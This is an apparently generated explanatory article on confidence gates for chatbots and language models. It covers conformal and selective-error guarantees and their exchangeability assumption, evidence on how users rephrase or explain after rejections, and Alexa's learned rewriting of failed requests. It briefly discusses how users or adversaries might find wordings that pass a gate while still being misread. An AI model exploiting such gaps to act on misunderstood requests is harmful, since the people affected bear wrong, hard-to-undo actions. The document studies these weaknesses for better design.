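# Users learning to phrase requests so they pass an AI confidence gate

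## Confidence gates and the guarantees behind them

A confidence gate is a rule that lets an AI system act on a request only if a confidence score reaches a threshold. When the score falls short, the system abstains by declining, replying that it does not know, or asking the user to rephrase. Designers put gates on chatbots and question-answering systems because a language model produces an answer to nearly any input, and its wrong answers are often as fluent as its right ones.

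Someone whose request fails a confidence gate can try other words and learn over time which ones pass. Some wordings may pass even though the system still has the meaning wrong. These accepted misunderstandings can do more harm than refusals, because the system acts on them and perhaps nobody notices. Whether gates push users or adversaries towards such wordings is a question of both human behaviour and statistics. Some gates come with a mathematical guarantee on how often accepted misunderstandings occur, but the guarantee assumes that new requests resemble the old ones used to set the threshold.

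### One request, four outcomes

A bank's chat assistant, for example, must match each typed request to one action on a fixed list. A customer who types "stop my card" may want to freeze the card for a weekend, cancel it for good, or end a subscription that charges it. A classifier scores every action, and the assistant interprets the request as the action with the highest score. The gate accepts that interpretation if its score meets the threshold. Both accepted and rejected interpretations can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives invented counts of these outcomes for 1,000 requests to the same assistant, once with a low threshold and once with a very high one.

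| Outcome | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and right | 760 | 30 |
| Accepted and wrong | 40 | 20 |
| Rejected, would have been right | 90 | 820 |
| Rejected, would have been wrong | 110 | 130 |

The joint error rate is the share of all requests that are both accepted and wrong, which is 4% at the low threshold and 2% at the high one. The selective error rate is the share of *accepted* requests that are wrong, which is 5% (40 of 800) at the low threshold and 40% (20 of 50) at the high one. The selective rate equals the joint rate divided by the acceptance rate, which is 80% at the low threshold and 5% at the high one.

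A bank that asked only for a joint rate below 5% could therefore meet its target with the high threshold, even though the assistant would turn away 95% of customers and misread two in five of the rest. It could also meet the target by rejecting everybody. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) control the joint rate for language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. They acknowledge that always abstaining has zero loss, so they look for the threshold with the fewest abstentions among those that meet the target.

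Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that the joint rate is the less useful number, because anyone can see whether the system answered. That seems right for the customer, who has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it. The bank's complaints department may still care more about the joint rate, because multiplying it by the day's traffic gives the number of wrong actions to undo.

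### A threshold for the joint rate

Suppose staff have established the true meaning of 999 past requests. These form the calibration set. The bank wants a joint error rate of at most α = 5% on the next request, and it has a fixed list of candidate thresholds, the highest of which rejects everything. For each threshold *t*, let *k(t)* be the number of calibration requests that the gate would accept and the assistant would get wrong. The rule is to take the lowest *t* for which

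$$\frac{k(t)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

With n = 999, this means k + 1 ≤ 50, so the bank can tolerate at most 49 accepted-and-wrong cases. Adding 1 counts the next request as if it were certain to go wrong. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, the left side exceeds 5% even when k is zero, and only the threshold that rejects everything is safe.

This is an instance of conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed from conformal prediction in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). Conformal prediction, begun by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the late 1990s, is a family of methods that turn any score, good or bad, into a guarantee on how often errors occur. The methods don't require knowing the distribution the data come from, but they do need one assumption, and the proof shows where it is used.

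Suppose an operator also knew the true meaning of the new request and chose the lowest threshold at which at most 50 of all 1,000 cases are accepted and wrong. Any threshold that passes the bank's real test, which allows at most 49 such cases, also passes this imaginary test, because the new request can add at most one such case. The real threshold is therefore at least as high as the imaginary one. Raising a threshold can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse, so the new request is no more likely to be accepted and wrong at the real threshold than at the imaginary one.

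The remaining step is to bound the probability that the new request is accepted and wrong at the imaginary threshold. The imaginary operator chooses that threshold from the 1,000 cases without regard to their order. If every ordering is equally probable, the new request is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, of which at most 50 are accepted and wrong. The probability is therefore at most 50/1,000, which is the target.

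That argument assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration requests and the new one would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this assumption, as do some dependent sequences. A request that a customer has reworded after a refusal may not, because the gate's refusal influenced its wording.

The 5% is also an average over the calibration sets that the bank might have drawn, and an unlucky set can yield a threshold whose true joint rate is higher. A bank that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold meets the 5% limit needs a wider margin, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n rather than the conformal margin's 1/n. With a margin calculated from Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest option, the allowance in this example drops from 49 cases to 11.

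### Why the selective rate needs a different bound

The proof relied on the loss never rising with the threshold, and the selective rate breaks that condition. In the table, the higher threshold halves the joint rate but multiplies the selective rate by eight, because it rejects a larger share of the right readings than of the wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for losses of this kind their rule can miss the target by an arbitrary amount.

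The difficulty would disappear if the score were perfectly calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other value. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, prove that the selective rate then cannot rise with the threshold. Real scores are some way from perfect calibration. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, measured average confidence of 74–97% in a set of open-weight language models whose actual error rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the task.

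The older solution comes from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may answer "don't know". Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, fix a threshold and look only at the calibration cases that pass it. Say there are *m* of them, *e* of which are wrong. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the number of wrong ones follows a binomial distribution, and one can solve for the error rate *b* at which so few errors would be a fluke of probability δ:

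$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{m}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta .$$

The true selective rate then exceeds *b* with probability below δ. With δ = 5%, *b* is about 3% if there are no errors among 100 accepted cases, and nearly 6% if there are none among 50. A bank that wants to certify 5% therefore cannot do so by accepting very few cases, because *b* would be above 5% even if none of them were errors.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the best would invalidate the stated probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv search by repeated halving, which takes about log₂ n steps (ten for 999 cases), and divide δ, the allowed chance that the guarantee fails, equally among the steps. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they asked for an error rate of at most 2% among accepted images, with 99.9% confidence. The resulting gate accepted 84.7% of the test images, and the classifier got 1.5%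 of those wrong.

Selective generation applies the same binomial bound to free text, where a right answer can take many forms. Comparing strings would mark good answers as errors, so Lee and colleagues count an answer as right if it logically entails the reference answer. With a target error rate of 25% and 98% confidence, their gate on GPT-3.5-Turbo accepted 73% of test questions, and 16% of the accepted answers were wrong. On the weaker Alpaca-7B, it accepted only 32% of questions, and 7% of the accepted answers were wrong.

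Newer work tries to assume only exchangeability. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) rewrites the selective target as a requirement that the joint rate minus α times the acceptance rate not exceed zero. He takes the lowest threshold that meets this requirement on the calibration set. If removing one case would move that threshold by at most K places in the ranking of scores, the excess over zero is at most 2·max(α, 1−α)·E[K]/(n+1). For α = 5%, n = 999 and an average K of 5, that is 0.95 percentage points. Bounding the excess in the selective rate requires dividing by the acceptance rate. Angelopoulos's corollary omits this division, which matters little for a gate that accepts 80% of requests but a great deal for one that accepts 5%.

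Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, reach a comparable result for a list of m candidate thresholds, with an excess of order √(log m / n). Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, certify the selective rate together with a minimum acceptance rate, so that a system can't achieve a low error rate by rejecting large numbers of inputs. Their method did better than a simpler bound on one image-segmentation benchmark and worse on another. It assumes independent draws, and Yu and Liu claim no protection if the distribution shifts.

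### Gates built on prediction sets

A gate can also use the number of readings that remain plausible. A conformal method scores how badly each reading fits the request, then sets a cut-off so that the true reading's score falls within it for a 1 − α share of the calibration set (for n = 999 and α = 5%, the cut-off is the 950th smallest score). For a new request, it keeps every reading whose score is within the cut-off. These readings form the prediction set, and coverage is the probability that the set contains the true reading. Under exchangeability, coverage is at least 95%, by the same argument as before, with "the set misses the true reading" replacing "accepted and wrong".

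This suits an assistant like the bank's, and a group that included staff of the bank ING built one. Their assistant, described in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024), acts on a request only when the request's prediction set holds a single intent. If the set holds a few, the assistant asks a clarifying question that lists them. If the set holds more intents than a chosen limit, which the group advises setting no higher than seven, the assistant asks the customer to rephrase or passes her to a human. The group tested the scheme on seven datasets, including one of about 20,000 Dutch banking requests with 61 possible intents.

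It is tempting to read 95% coverage as "when the assistant acts, it is right 95% of the time". It does not follow. Coverage is an average over all sets, and the large ones, which contain the truth easily, can make up for errors among the small ones. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, work out the error among single-label sets when there are only two labels. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is, so all remaining errors fall on the single-label sets:

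$$\text{error among single-label sets}=\frac{\alpha-P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{single})}.$$

The formula holds for the version of conformal prediction whose error rate is exactly α. If α is 5%, 40% of sets hold one label and none are empty, the error rate among the requests that the gate accepts is 12.5%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that earlier papers used inconsistent formulas for this rate. With more than two readings, the formula gives an upper limit, since some of the larger sets will be wrong too.

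An operator can estimate the figure afterwards from the share of single-label sets, but cannot fix it in advance by choosing α. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) advises against using set size as a gate and recommends selective classification instead. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers a partial remedy, a score that makes single-label sets more common and so spreads the same errors over more acceptances. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) offers another, with one threshold for which requests to accept and a second for how large a set to return for them.

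All the guarantees so far are averages over requests. Den Hengst and colleagues say that theirs holds on average, not for a particular input. Suppose nine tenths of the bank's requests come from people who write like most of the calibration customers, and the assistant accepts and misreads 2% of those requests. The other tenth come from people with less usual phrasing, and the assistant accepts and misreads 32% of theirs. The overall joint rate is exactly 5%, so the bank has met its target, but the guarantee doesn't protect a given customer or wording from being in the tenth with the higher rate. It also doesn't rule out a wording that the assistant misreads every time with a high score. Scores that measure how well a model's repeated answers agree have the same limitation. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues concede that such scores cannot catch a model that is completely confident in a wrong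 answer.

### Conformal abstention in 2026

By 2026 the basic method is well established for language models, and much of the new work concerns when it fails. Kotte examines when a gate can reach a target error rate α among the requests it accepts. Let μ be the error rate without a gate. Even if the gate rejected only requests that the model would get wrong, it would have to reject at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all requests. For a 72-billion-parameter model that made 24% errors in picking out names from news text, a 10% target requires rejecting at least 15.6% of requests. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions where the smaller models averaged 80% errors, the same target requires rejecting at least 78%. Statistical refinements cannot lower this minimum, but a stronger model can by reducing μ.

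Kotte then ran 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, the most successful of three bounds certified 80 of them. When he calibrated a gate on one dataset and used it on another where μ exceeded the target, the selective error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Xu and colleagues let the operator set the acceptance rate and then bound the share of right answers. They report that an average of 75% of accepted answers were correct across six datasets, which is a selective error of 25%. Their bound uses the share of right answers observed in the calibration set in place of the true share, so it is closer to a good estimate than to a strict guarantee.

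The shift can also come from how the model is run. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets, keeping the task fixed and changing only the numerical precision of the models' weights and the temperature, which controls how random their output is. These changes alone altered the scores enough that the usual evaluation substantially overstated reliability. A bank that compresses its model to save money would have to calibrate again.

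The guarantee also depends on who decides that an answer was wrong. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) studies abstention in text-to-SQL, the translation of typed questions into database queries. According to its subtitle, execution labels "set the reported risk". The bank has the same problem if it counts a request as understood because the customer did not complain. Every accepted misunderstanding the customer missed would enter the calibration set as a success, and the threshold would be too low.

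*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its acceptance thresholds on held-out data, as conformal methods do, but does not claim conformal validity, citing distribution shift and non-exchangeable data. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, similarly criticize the certified methods for assuming independent draws from a fixed distribution and a known right answer for every calibration case. A deployed system mostly gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers it gives, so they update the threshold as the system runs.

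## What users do after a failed request: a banking chatbot and Claude.ai

When a gate rejects a request, the user can rephrase it, explain what went wrong, or give up. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) counts a second message as a reformulation if it means the same as the first, and as a repair if it directly corrects the misunderstanding, as when a user writes that she meant JavaScript and not Python. Unlike a repair, a reformulation gives the system no new information, so if it passes where the first message failed, the wording alone made the difference. The new wording may be clearer, or the system may score it highly and still misread it.

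Two large records show how often people do each. One is from 2017 and covers a bank's chatbot that declined messages it could not recognise. The other is from 2026 and covers Claude.ai, the website where people chat with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Claude.ai has no numerical gate, but its record is more recent and much larger.

### The bank's customers mostly gave up

Li, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies*, studied a Taiwanese bank's Facebook Messenger chatbot, which answered general questions about exchange rates, credit cards, home loans and investments. IBM's Watson service assigned an intent and a confidence score to each message. The researchers coded the logs from May to July 2017 by hand, leaving out small talk, exchanges they could not reconstruct, and failures too late in July to tell whether the customer came back. That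 left 17,136 exchanges with 1,685 customers.

In 1,607 of these exchanges, the conversation failed to move forward. Most of the failures involved messages that the researchers could easily understand. In 45.2% of failures, the chatbot found no intent in such a message, replied that it was not sure of the meaning, and asked the customer to rephrase or to leave a message on the bank's website (an abstention). In 43.0%, it mistook the message for a different request and answered that one (an accepted misunderstanding). The remaining 12% or so involved messages in a form the chatbot did not expect, such as half a sentence or a further explanation of something the customer had already written.

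Customers typed 6,251 of the messages, and 1,565 of those failed. If typed failures split between misunderstandings and abstentions in the same proportion as all failures (47% to 53%), the chatbot misunderstood roughly 12% of typed messages (the joint error rate) and accepted about 87%. Its selective error rate was therefore between 13% and 14%. Accepted misunderstandings were nearly as common as rejections, even before anyone had tried to get past a rejection.

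Li and colleagues also recorded what customers did after each failure.

| What the customer did next | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Rephrased the message | 8.8% |
| Added words | 6.7% |
| Repeated the message | 5.8% |
| Asked about a new topic within the same subject | 5.5% |
| Removed words | 4.8% |
| Changed the message in some other way | 3.6% |
| Left the subject temporarily | 27.2% |
| Stayed away from the chatbot for more than ten days | 17.6% |
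| Left the subject for more than ten days | 13.5% |
| Left the conversation for between 30 minutes and ten days | 6.7% |

Li and colleagues group the first six rows as reformulation (35%) and the other four as attempts to quit (65%). Their reformulation category is wider than the definition above because it includes adding words, which may supply what was missing, and asking about a new topic, which changes the request. Without those two rows, reformulation in the strict sense followed at most 23% of failures.

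Because many customers quit after a failed request, those who try again are a selected group, which matters for exchangeability. About 15% of customers abandoned the chatbot after a first failure and 26% after a second in a row, but the share who quit fell sharply after four failures. Li and colleagues suggest that people who put up with four failures are also more willing to use trial and error. Second and third attempts therefore come from more persistent customers than first attempts do, and probably concern requests that are harder to classify. A calibration set of first attempts would not represent them, even if nobody had learned anything about the gate.

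After ordinary messages, customers responded to rejections and wrong answers in much the same way, even though the rejection message asked them to reword. Their responses differed when they had added an explanation or the end of an unfinished message. When the chatbot rejected such an addition, more than half of the customers stayed away for more than ten days. When it misread the addition instead, the share who left was roughly half as large. These groups are small (about 40 rejected explanations and 18 rejected endings), so the exact shares are unreliable.

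Li and colleagues therefore suggest lowering the confidence threshold for intents that customers often elaborate on, so that the chatbot rejects fewer of those messages, and raising it for intents where a misreading drives customers away. Lowering the threshold might keep customers in the conversation, but the chatbot would misunderstand some of the messages it would otherwise have rejected and give those customers the wrong answer.

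Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, give a reason to be wary of that exchange. They studied a telephone system for booking conference rooms, which rejected any interpretation whose confidence score fell below a preset threshold. They estimated that misunderstandings reduced the log-odds of completing a booking 2.24 times as much as turns that the system rejected or could not interpret at all. The ratio would differ for other tasks. It is also based on completed bookings, whereas Li and colleagues' advice concerns whether customers return, and a bank could easily improve one at the expense of the other.

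### Menus and confirmation

Customers at the Taiwanese bank could often click a button instead of typing. Typed messages failed 25% of the time and clicks 0.4%. Buttons must account for some of this gap, because a classifier doesn't have to guess what a click means. But the chatbot offered buttons when it already had a short list of likely next steps, while most failures came from open questions that customers had to phrase themselves. A click also counts as progress whenever the conversation moves on, even if the customer chose the nearest option because no button matched what she wanted.

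Some customers typed a button's text instead of clicking it, and added a question mark or another word. Li and colleagues found that the chatbot sometimes failed on these messages, perhaps because it expected the button's exact words. A single extra character could make a message fail even when it didn't change the meaning.

Buttons also seem to reduce rewording. Zhang, Wang and Balog (2022), in *Analyzing and Simulating User Utterance Reformulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, observed less of it with chatbots that offered suggested replies. Den Hengst and colleagues' banking assistant does something similar when it lists the few intents still in its prediction set.

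A system that has only one plausible guess can ask the user to confirm it. Rasa, a widely used toolkit for building chatbots, supports both this and the simpler approach. In the simpler version, any message whose confidence falls below a threshold (0.7 in the example) gets the reply that the assistant did not understand, with a request to rephrase. Rasa's *Fallback and Human Handoff* also sets out a "two-stage fallback":

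1. The assistant classifies a message with low confidence and asks the user whether its best guess is right.
2. If the user says yes, the assistant carries on as if the confidence had been high from the start. If she says no, it asks her to rephrase.
3. The assistant classifies the new wording. If the confidence is high, it carries on without another question. If the confidence is still low, it asks her to confirm the new guess.
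4. If she says yes, it carries on. If she says no again, it takes a final fallback action, such as passing her to a human. The default action is a stock apology and a reset of the conversation.

Suppose a customer has mislaid her card and types "stop my card", meaning to freeze it for the weekend. The classifier's best guess is permanent cancellation, with a score of 0.55. If the assistant only asks her to rephrase, she doesn't learn about this guess. She might try "block card", which could score 0.85 for cancellation, and the assistant would cancel the card. In the two-stage version, the assistant first asks whether she wants to cancel permanently, and she can say no. She then knows which misunderstanding to avoid, and may write "freeze it until Monday" instead.

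Confirmation also saves correct guesses that a gate would otherwise discard. In Bohus and Rudnicky's booking system, about 40% of the interpretations that fell below the threshold were correct. A caller could have confirmed each of those with a "yes", but the system asked for something else and risked a new error on the next turn.

Step 3 of the two-stage procedure lets a rephrased message with a high score pass without confirmation. If the customer answers no and then types "block card", the assistant cancels the card after all. It would be safer to confirm every request that follows a rejection, whatever its score, at least when the action is hard to undo. A request that scores highly the first time also skips the whole procedure. Rasa partly addresses this with a second threshold, a minimum difference between the scores of the two most likely intents. That would catch a message if "freeze"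 and "cancel" nearly tie, but not if the classifier is confidently wrong.

Some experimental evidence suggests that confirmation reduces failed corrections. *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, 2006) analysed 152 calls by 39 students to a telephone system for train times. In one version, the system led the conversation and explicitly confirmed what it had heard. Callers to that version made 1.3 corrections per task, of which the system misrecognised 0.3. In a version where the caller led and the system confirmed nothing, the figures were 7.1 and 4.8. Callers also said they would be more likely to use the confirming version in future (3.5 against 1.7 on a five-point scale). The two versions also differed in who led the conversation, so the improvement can't be attributed to confirmation alone.

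Clarifying questions have a similar effect with current language models. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment with 180 participants, people sent a follow-up request on 54% of trials when the model answered directly and on 40% when it asked clarifying questions. The answers may have fitted better after clarification, or people who had answered a few questions may have felt understood and checked the result less carefully.

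### Claude.ai users mostly explained

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations sampled from Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis with its tool Clio, which uses a language model to label and cluster conversations, and gave the researchers only aggregated results. The researchers looked for friction, which they define as anything in a conversation that slows the user's progress towards a goal, including wrong answers, vague requests, rounds of clarification and outright failures.

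Friction occurred in 49.7% of conversations. In 42.0% of those, the user left something unspecified and Claude then misinterpreted the request. These cases are the closest in the data to the bank's accepted misunderstandings, because Claude acted on one reading of an ambiguous request.

Users responded with repair in 49.7% of the conversations with friction (coincidentally the same as the previous figure), or about 62,000, and with reformulation in 22.3%, or about 28,000. Rewording alone was less common than 22.3%, because the reformulation figure includes some users who changed how they delivered their material, for example by uploading a screenshot when Claude could not open a link. Some users also pressed Claude to go ahead after it had refused a request.

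The labelling model classified friction as ending productively (with a clarification or a better result), unproductively, or with a mixed outcome. Repair ended productively in 61.8% of cases. Purely linguistic reformulation, in which users changed only their wording, ended unproductively in 19.8%. Because some outcomes were mixed, subtracting 19.8% from 100% doesn't give the share of reformulations that ended productively, so the two figures can't be compared directly. But Shao and colleagues report that reformulation led to unproductive outcomes more often than other kinds of response did.

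Users who challenged the model's reasoning (81.5%) or corrected a factual error (76.8%) had the highest success rates. But these users had already identified the problem, and problems that a user can identify may be easier to resolve whatever she does. The rates therefore don't show that users who reworded their requests would have done better to explain what was wrong.

The labels are also uncertain. The researchers tested each labelling question on ten conversations from a public dataset, where the model's labels at first matched human labels 56% of the time. They then revised the instructions until the labels matched on all ten. Matching the examples used for the revisions is weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere, and privacy rules prevented the team from checking labels against the Claude.ai conversations. Moderate labelling errors probably wouldn't reverse the wide gap between repair and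 reformulation, but the outcome rates are more sensitive to such errors.

### Does rejection teach wording or prompt explanation?

These records could mean that rejection gradually trains users to write for the classifier, as they try variations and remember the ones that pass. Or they could mean that rejection prompts users to explain what they meant. The difference matters because in the first case users choose wordings for their scores, while in the second they add evidence about their meaning.

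Explanation was more common in the Claude.ai data, where repair occurred more than twice as often as reformulation. But Claude usually gives an answer, and a wrong answer shows the user which misreading to correct, while a message that says only "please rephrase" does not. *Try, Try, Try Again* (Myers, Laris Pardo and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier finding that even an incorrect response tells users more about why a command failed than a generic error message does. Claude can also use a correction, because it reads the new message together with the earlier ones. The Taiwanese chatbot treated each message separately, so "no, only for the weekend" would have been an incomplete request.

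However, the bank's customers responded to ordinary misreadings much as they did to rejections, even though a misreading showed them what the chatbot had got wrong. Perhaps they could see that explanations did not work, or a phone call was easier.

The wording of the rejection has a clearer effect. In the train-information system, callers heard a message asking them to repeat themselves after a rejection. Litman and colleagues found that 59% of corrections after a rejection were repetitions and only 6% added information. After a misrecognition, when no such message had played, 33% were repetitions and 40% left something out. In Bohus and Rudnicky's experiment, where the system chose among ten recovery messages at random, 64% of callers rephrased when asked to. People tend to follow the message, so users who are asked only to rephrase will mostly do that. Designers therefore have some control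 over which of the two readings turns out to be right.

When people keep rewording a request, their messages often get shorter. Zhang and colleagues recruited 150 people to use five chatbots that recommended films, music or travel, and told them to persist until they received a suggestion they liked. Participants typically rephrased first, then simplified, then gave up. One asked for a taxi from the airport, was asked to rephrase, and replied "A cab." The shorter message has fewer words that a classifier could misinterpret, but it omits the pickup location. If simplified requests score higher despite containing less information, a confidence gate would encourage wordings that the chatbot is likely to misinterpret. This is a conjecture, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure confidence scores.

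Users explained more in an experiment by Myers and colleagues, in which 50 people each used a voice-controlled calendar for about 14 minutes. When a command failed, participants were quick to add details such as a date or time, and they also simplified or repeated themselves. They were slower to try a new keyword. The twelve who relied most on adding detail finished sooner and with fewer commands than the sixteen who relied on repetition. Many participants also got the second task right on their first attempt, perhaps because it resembled the previous task. If so, people can learn within minutes how to phrase commands that a system accepts.

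Other evidence of learning is weaker. Litman and colleagues found that the system recognised later corrections in a series less accurately than earlier ones, and took this as a sign that callers were not learning to adapt. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in how experienced and inexperienced users reworded their requests. Customers of the Taiwanese chatbot averaged only 1.7 sessions, which gave them little opportunity to study a gate. On balance, ordinary users seem more likely to quit, repeat their request or shorten it than to work out systematically what passes. That offers little reassurance about a system that people use every day at work or that an adversary has a reason to study.

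### How often a reworded request passes and is still wrong

The most important number for a gate is the share of reworded requests that it accepts but the system still misunderstands, and none of these findings includes it. Li and colleagues count successive failures but don't report how often a rejection led to an accepted misunderstanding on the next attempt. Shao and colleagues measure whether friction was productive, and a user who unknowingly accepts a wrong answer could count as a success in their data. No published study seems to report the figure for typed requests.

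In Bohus and Rudnicky's experiment, a spoken system correctly understood 48.6% of the turns that followed a request to rephrase. The rest were either misunderstood or rejected, and the recovery rate doesn't separate the two. The rate was 33.7% when the system asked callers to repeat themselves and 64.4%, the highest, when it moved on to a different question. This suggests that a second attempt at the same request is often a poor use of the caller's turn.

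The most direct evidence comes from Litman and colleagues, whose train-information system rejected a turn when its acoustic confidence fell below a threshold that the designers had set by hand. The system misrecognised corrections more often than other turns but was no more likely to reject them. As a result, it misunderstood and accepted a larger share of corrections than of other turns. The error rate also tended to rise over a series of corrections, from 43% for the first to 63% for the third, though it fell to 51% for the fourth.

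Part of this result is specific to speech. People correcting a machine often speak louder and more slowly, which the recognisers of the time handled badly. The researchers heard such exaggerated speech in 52% of corrections and 12% of other turns. Exaggerated speech cannot fully explain the result, because the system also misrecognised 52% of the corrections spoken normally. A more serious limitation is that the comparison combines corrections of every kind. Of the 672 corrections, 518 directly followed a misrecognition and only 128 a rejection, so the result may not hold for people whose request the gate had just rejected.

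A bank could measure the missing rate from its own logs. It would need to link each rejected request to the customer's next attempt and have staff determine what the customer meant in a random sample of the attempts that passed. The Taiwanese logs already contained the sequence of messages, the intent Watson assigned and its confidence score. The researchers had also judged whether each exchange went wrong.

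## How Alexa learned from its users' rephrasings

Amazon had similar logs for its voice assistant Alexa, and used them without having staff work out what each customer had meant. When a customer rephrased a request that Alexa had failed to handle, the log contained both the failed wording and the one that seemed to work. Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues describe a system that collected such sequences from millions of customers in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2020). If a later customer used the failed wording, the system silently replaced it with the successful one before Alexa interpreted it.

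Some of Alexa's refusals occurred because it had misheard a name and could find no such artist, not because of a low confidence score. But the refused customer was in the same position as one whose request falls below a threshold, and replacing the wording could get Alexa to act on a request it would otherwise have refused. Later customers didn't have to discover which wording passed, because the system applied it for them. Alexa didn't ask them to confirm the replacement, because Ponnusamy and colleagues considered routine confirmation an annoyance in itself.

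### From three sessions to one rewrite

The team took three months of anonymised logs and split each customer's requests into sessions wherever more than 45 seconds passed between them. Alexa's language-understanding software then reduced each request to an interpretation with a subject area, an intent and details such as a song name. Asking Alexa to "play" or "put on" the same title usually produced the same interpretation, so the team could pool requests that differed only in phrasing.

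A session counted as a failure if the customer's last word was something like "stop", or if she left after Alexa reported an error or found no match. Every other session counted as a success. Ponnusamy and colleagues illustrate the method with three sessions in which customers wanted the album *Despicable Me*.

| Session | Requests as Alexa heard them | End |
|---|---|---|
| A | "play stickable me", then "can you play stickable me" | Failure |
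| B | "put on stickable me", then "play songs from stickable me", then "play despicable me" | Success |
| C | "play stickable me", then "play the album stickable me", then "play despicable me" | Success |

Alexa interpreted three of these wordings ("play", "can you play" and "put on") as a request for a song called "Stickable Me". That interpretation occurs four times in the table. It leads once to itself, once to failure, once to "songs from stickable me" and once to "the album stickable me", so each of these transitions gets a probability of 1/4. The last two interpretations always lead to "despicable me", which always leads to success.

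These probabilities define an absorbing Markov chain, a random walk that moves between interpretations until it reaches success or failure and stops. Let *x* be the probability that a walk starting from the song "Stickable Me" reaches "despicable me". The walk can return to its start (and try again), fail, or take one of the two routes that lead there, so

$$x=\tfrac14x+\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac14+\tfrac14,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x=\tfrac23 .$$

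The original interpretation never led directly to success, so its figure is 0. Since 2/3 is greater than 0, the system rewrites "play stickable me" as "play despicable me".

With about a million interpretations, the general rule needs matrices. If *Q* holds the transition probabilities between interpretations, and $p_t^{+}$ is the probability that interpretation *t* leads directly to success, then the score for replacing *s* with *t* is

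$$\text{score}(s\to t)=N_{s,t}\;p_t^{+},\qquad N=I+Q+Q^2+\cdots=(I-Q)^{-1}.$$

$N_{s,t}$ is the expected number of visits to *t* by a walk that starts at *s*. Multiplying it by $p_t^{+}$ gives the probability that the walk ends in success with *t* as its last request. The system picks the *t* with the highest probability, and leaves the request unchanged if that is *s*. In practice, Amazon followed paths for at most five steps and required a minimum number of customers before using the probabilities.

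The score therefore measures where customers ended up, which may not be what they first wanted. Suppose 100 people ask for a new song that Alexa cannot find. Forty-five give up, 20 find a wording that works, and 35 settle for the same hit by another artist and let it play. The hit scores 0.35 and the correct wording 0.20, so the system would replace every request for the new song with a request for the hit. Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects* acknowledges that the system could learn an invalid substitution when frustrated customers repeatedly chose the same chart-topping song.

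### Most learned wordings were better

Such cases were a minority. Annotators judged 5,679 distinct pairs of requests and rewrites and found 93.4% of the rewrites accurate. For each rewrite that worsened the customer's experience, 12 improved it. A neural network that Amazon trained on individual rephrasings was only 55.2% accurate on the same requests. The successful rewrites corrected mishearings ("play maj and dragons" became "play imagine dragons") and phrases that Alexa had heard correctly but could not interpret ("don't ever play that song again" became "thumbs down this song").

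Amazon then compared rewriting with no rewriting among live customers for more than two weeks. Rewriting reduced defects, or exchanges that left the customer dissatisfied, by over 30%. Three months after release, 11.8 rewrites did significantly better than the original wording for every one that did significantly worse, so about one in 13 rewrites with a clear effect did harm. This ratio counts each distinct rewrite once, however many requests it changed, and leaves out rewrites too rare for a clear result.

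Pooling data from many customers helps because one customer's second request is weak evidence about the first. Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017), in *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*, examined 1,000 pairs of similar consecutive requests to a Japanese assistant. In 38.7% of the pairs, the assistant had made no error with the first request. A customer might ask for today's weather and then tomorrow's. Across many customers, most sessions that reach a successful request end there, which keeps that request's score high enough to prevent a rewrite. Unusual changes of mind are also spread over many different requests, while a good correction tends to recur.

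But pooling doesn't remove errors that many customers share, and it can override a minority's preferences. "Play carter five by lil wayne" became "play carter four by lil wayne", probably because the newer album was not yet available and customers settled for the older one. In an extended article with the same title, Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that a rewrite that helps most customers may make results worse for those with other preferences.

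### Silence counted as success

Ponnusamy and colleagues define success as the absence of failure. This is often reasonable for music, because people quickly notice the wrong song. Amazon Science gives the example of a customer letting a song play for a substantial time, which is better evidence of success than silence alone. But under the 45-second rule, a customer who took a minute to notice an error and object would have started a new session, and the earlier one would have been marked as a success.

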